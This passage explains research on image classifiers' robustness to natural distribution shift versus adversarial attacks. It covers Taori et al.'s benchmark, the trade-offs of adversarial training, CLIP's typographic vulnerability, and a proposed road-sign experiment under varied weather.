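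In the broadest comparison, Taori and others (2020) tested 204 networks on artificially altered images and on photographs that differed naturally from the training images. Robustness to the artificial changes poorly predicted robustness to the natural differences. Training on larger, more varied sets of images improved robustness to the natural differences most.

Adversarial training can even make natural performance worse. Suppose 95% of the stop signs in a training set have trees behind them and 95% of the speed-limit signs have buildings. A network could score 95% using only the background, but it would score 50% on a test set where each sign appears equally often with each background. If adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fine details of the sign because an attacker could alter them, the network may rely more on the background and score lower on that test set.

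*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses this kind of misleading association. It confirms that the conflict can occur but finds that adversarial changes sometimes improve performance on shifted data. The outcome depends on how strong the misleading association is and how easily the network can separate the categories by their features. The results are mainly theoretical, so they explain why experiments might disagree but do not predict what would happen with a particular car.

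Robustness to natural variation does not guarantee resistance to attack either. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures and released in 2021, classified about 77% of Hendrycks's difficult photographs correctly. Yet OpenAI's researchers made it classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a handwritten "iPod" label on the fruit. The attack worked because the training that helped CLIP with unusual photographs had also taught it to read text in images.

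Researchers could measure robustness to attacks and to weather and lighting on the same objects by filming an approach to each of 50 signs in three versions: bare, with designed stickers, and with random stickers of the same size. They would repeat this at noon, at dusk, in rain and facing a low sun, for 600 recordings in total. The bare signs would show how much weather and lighting matter, and comparing designed with random stickers would isolate the effect of the attack. Ten networks, some of them adversarially trained, could then process the same recordings. If the networks that best resist the stickers are not also the best in rain and low sun, a car maker would have to test for each separately.
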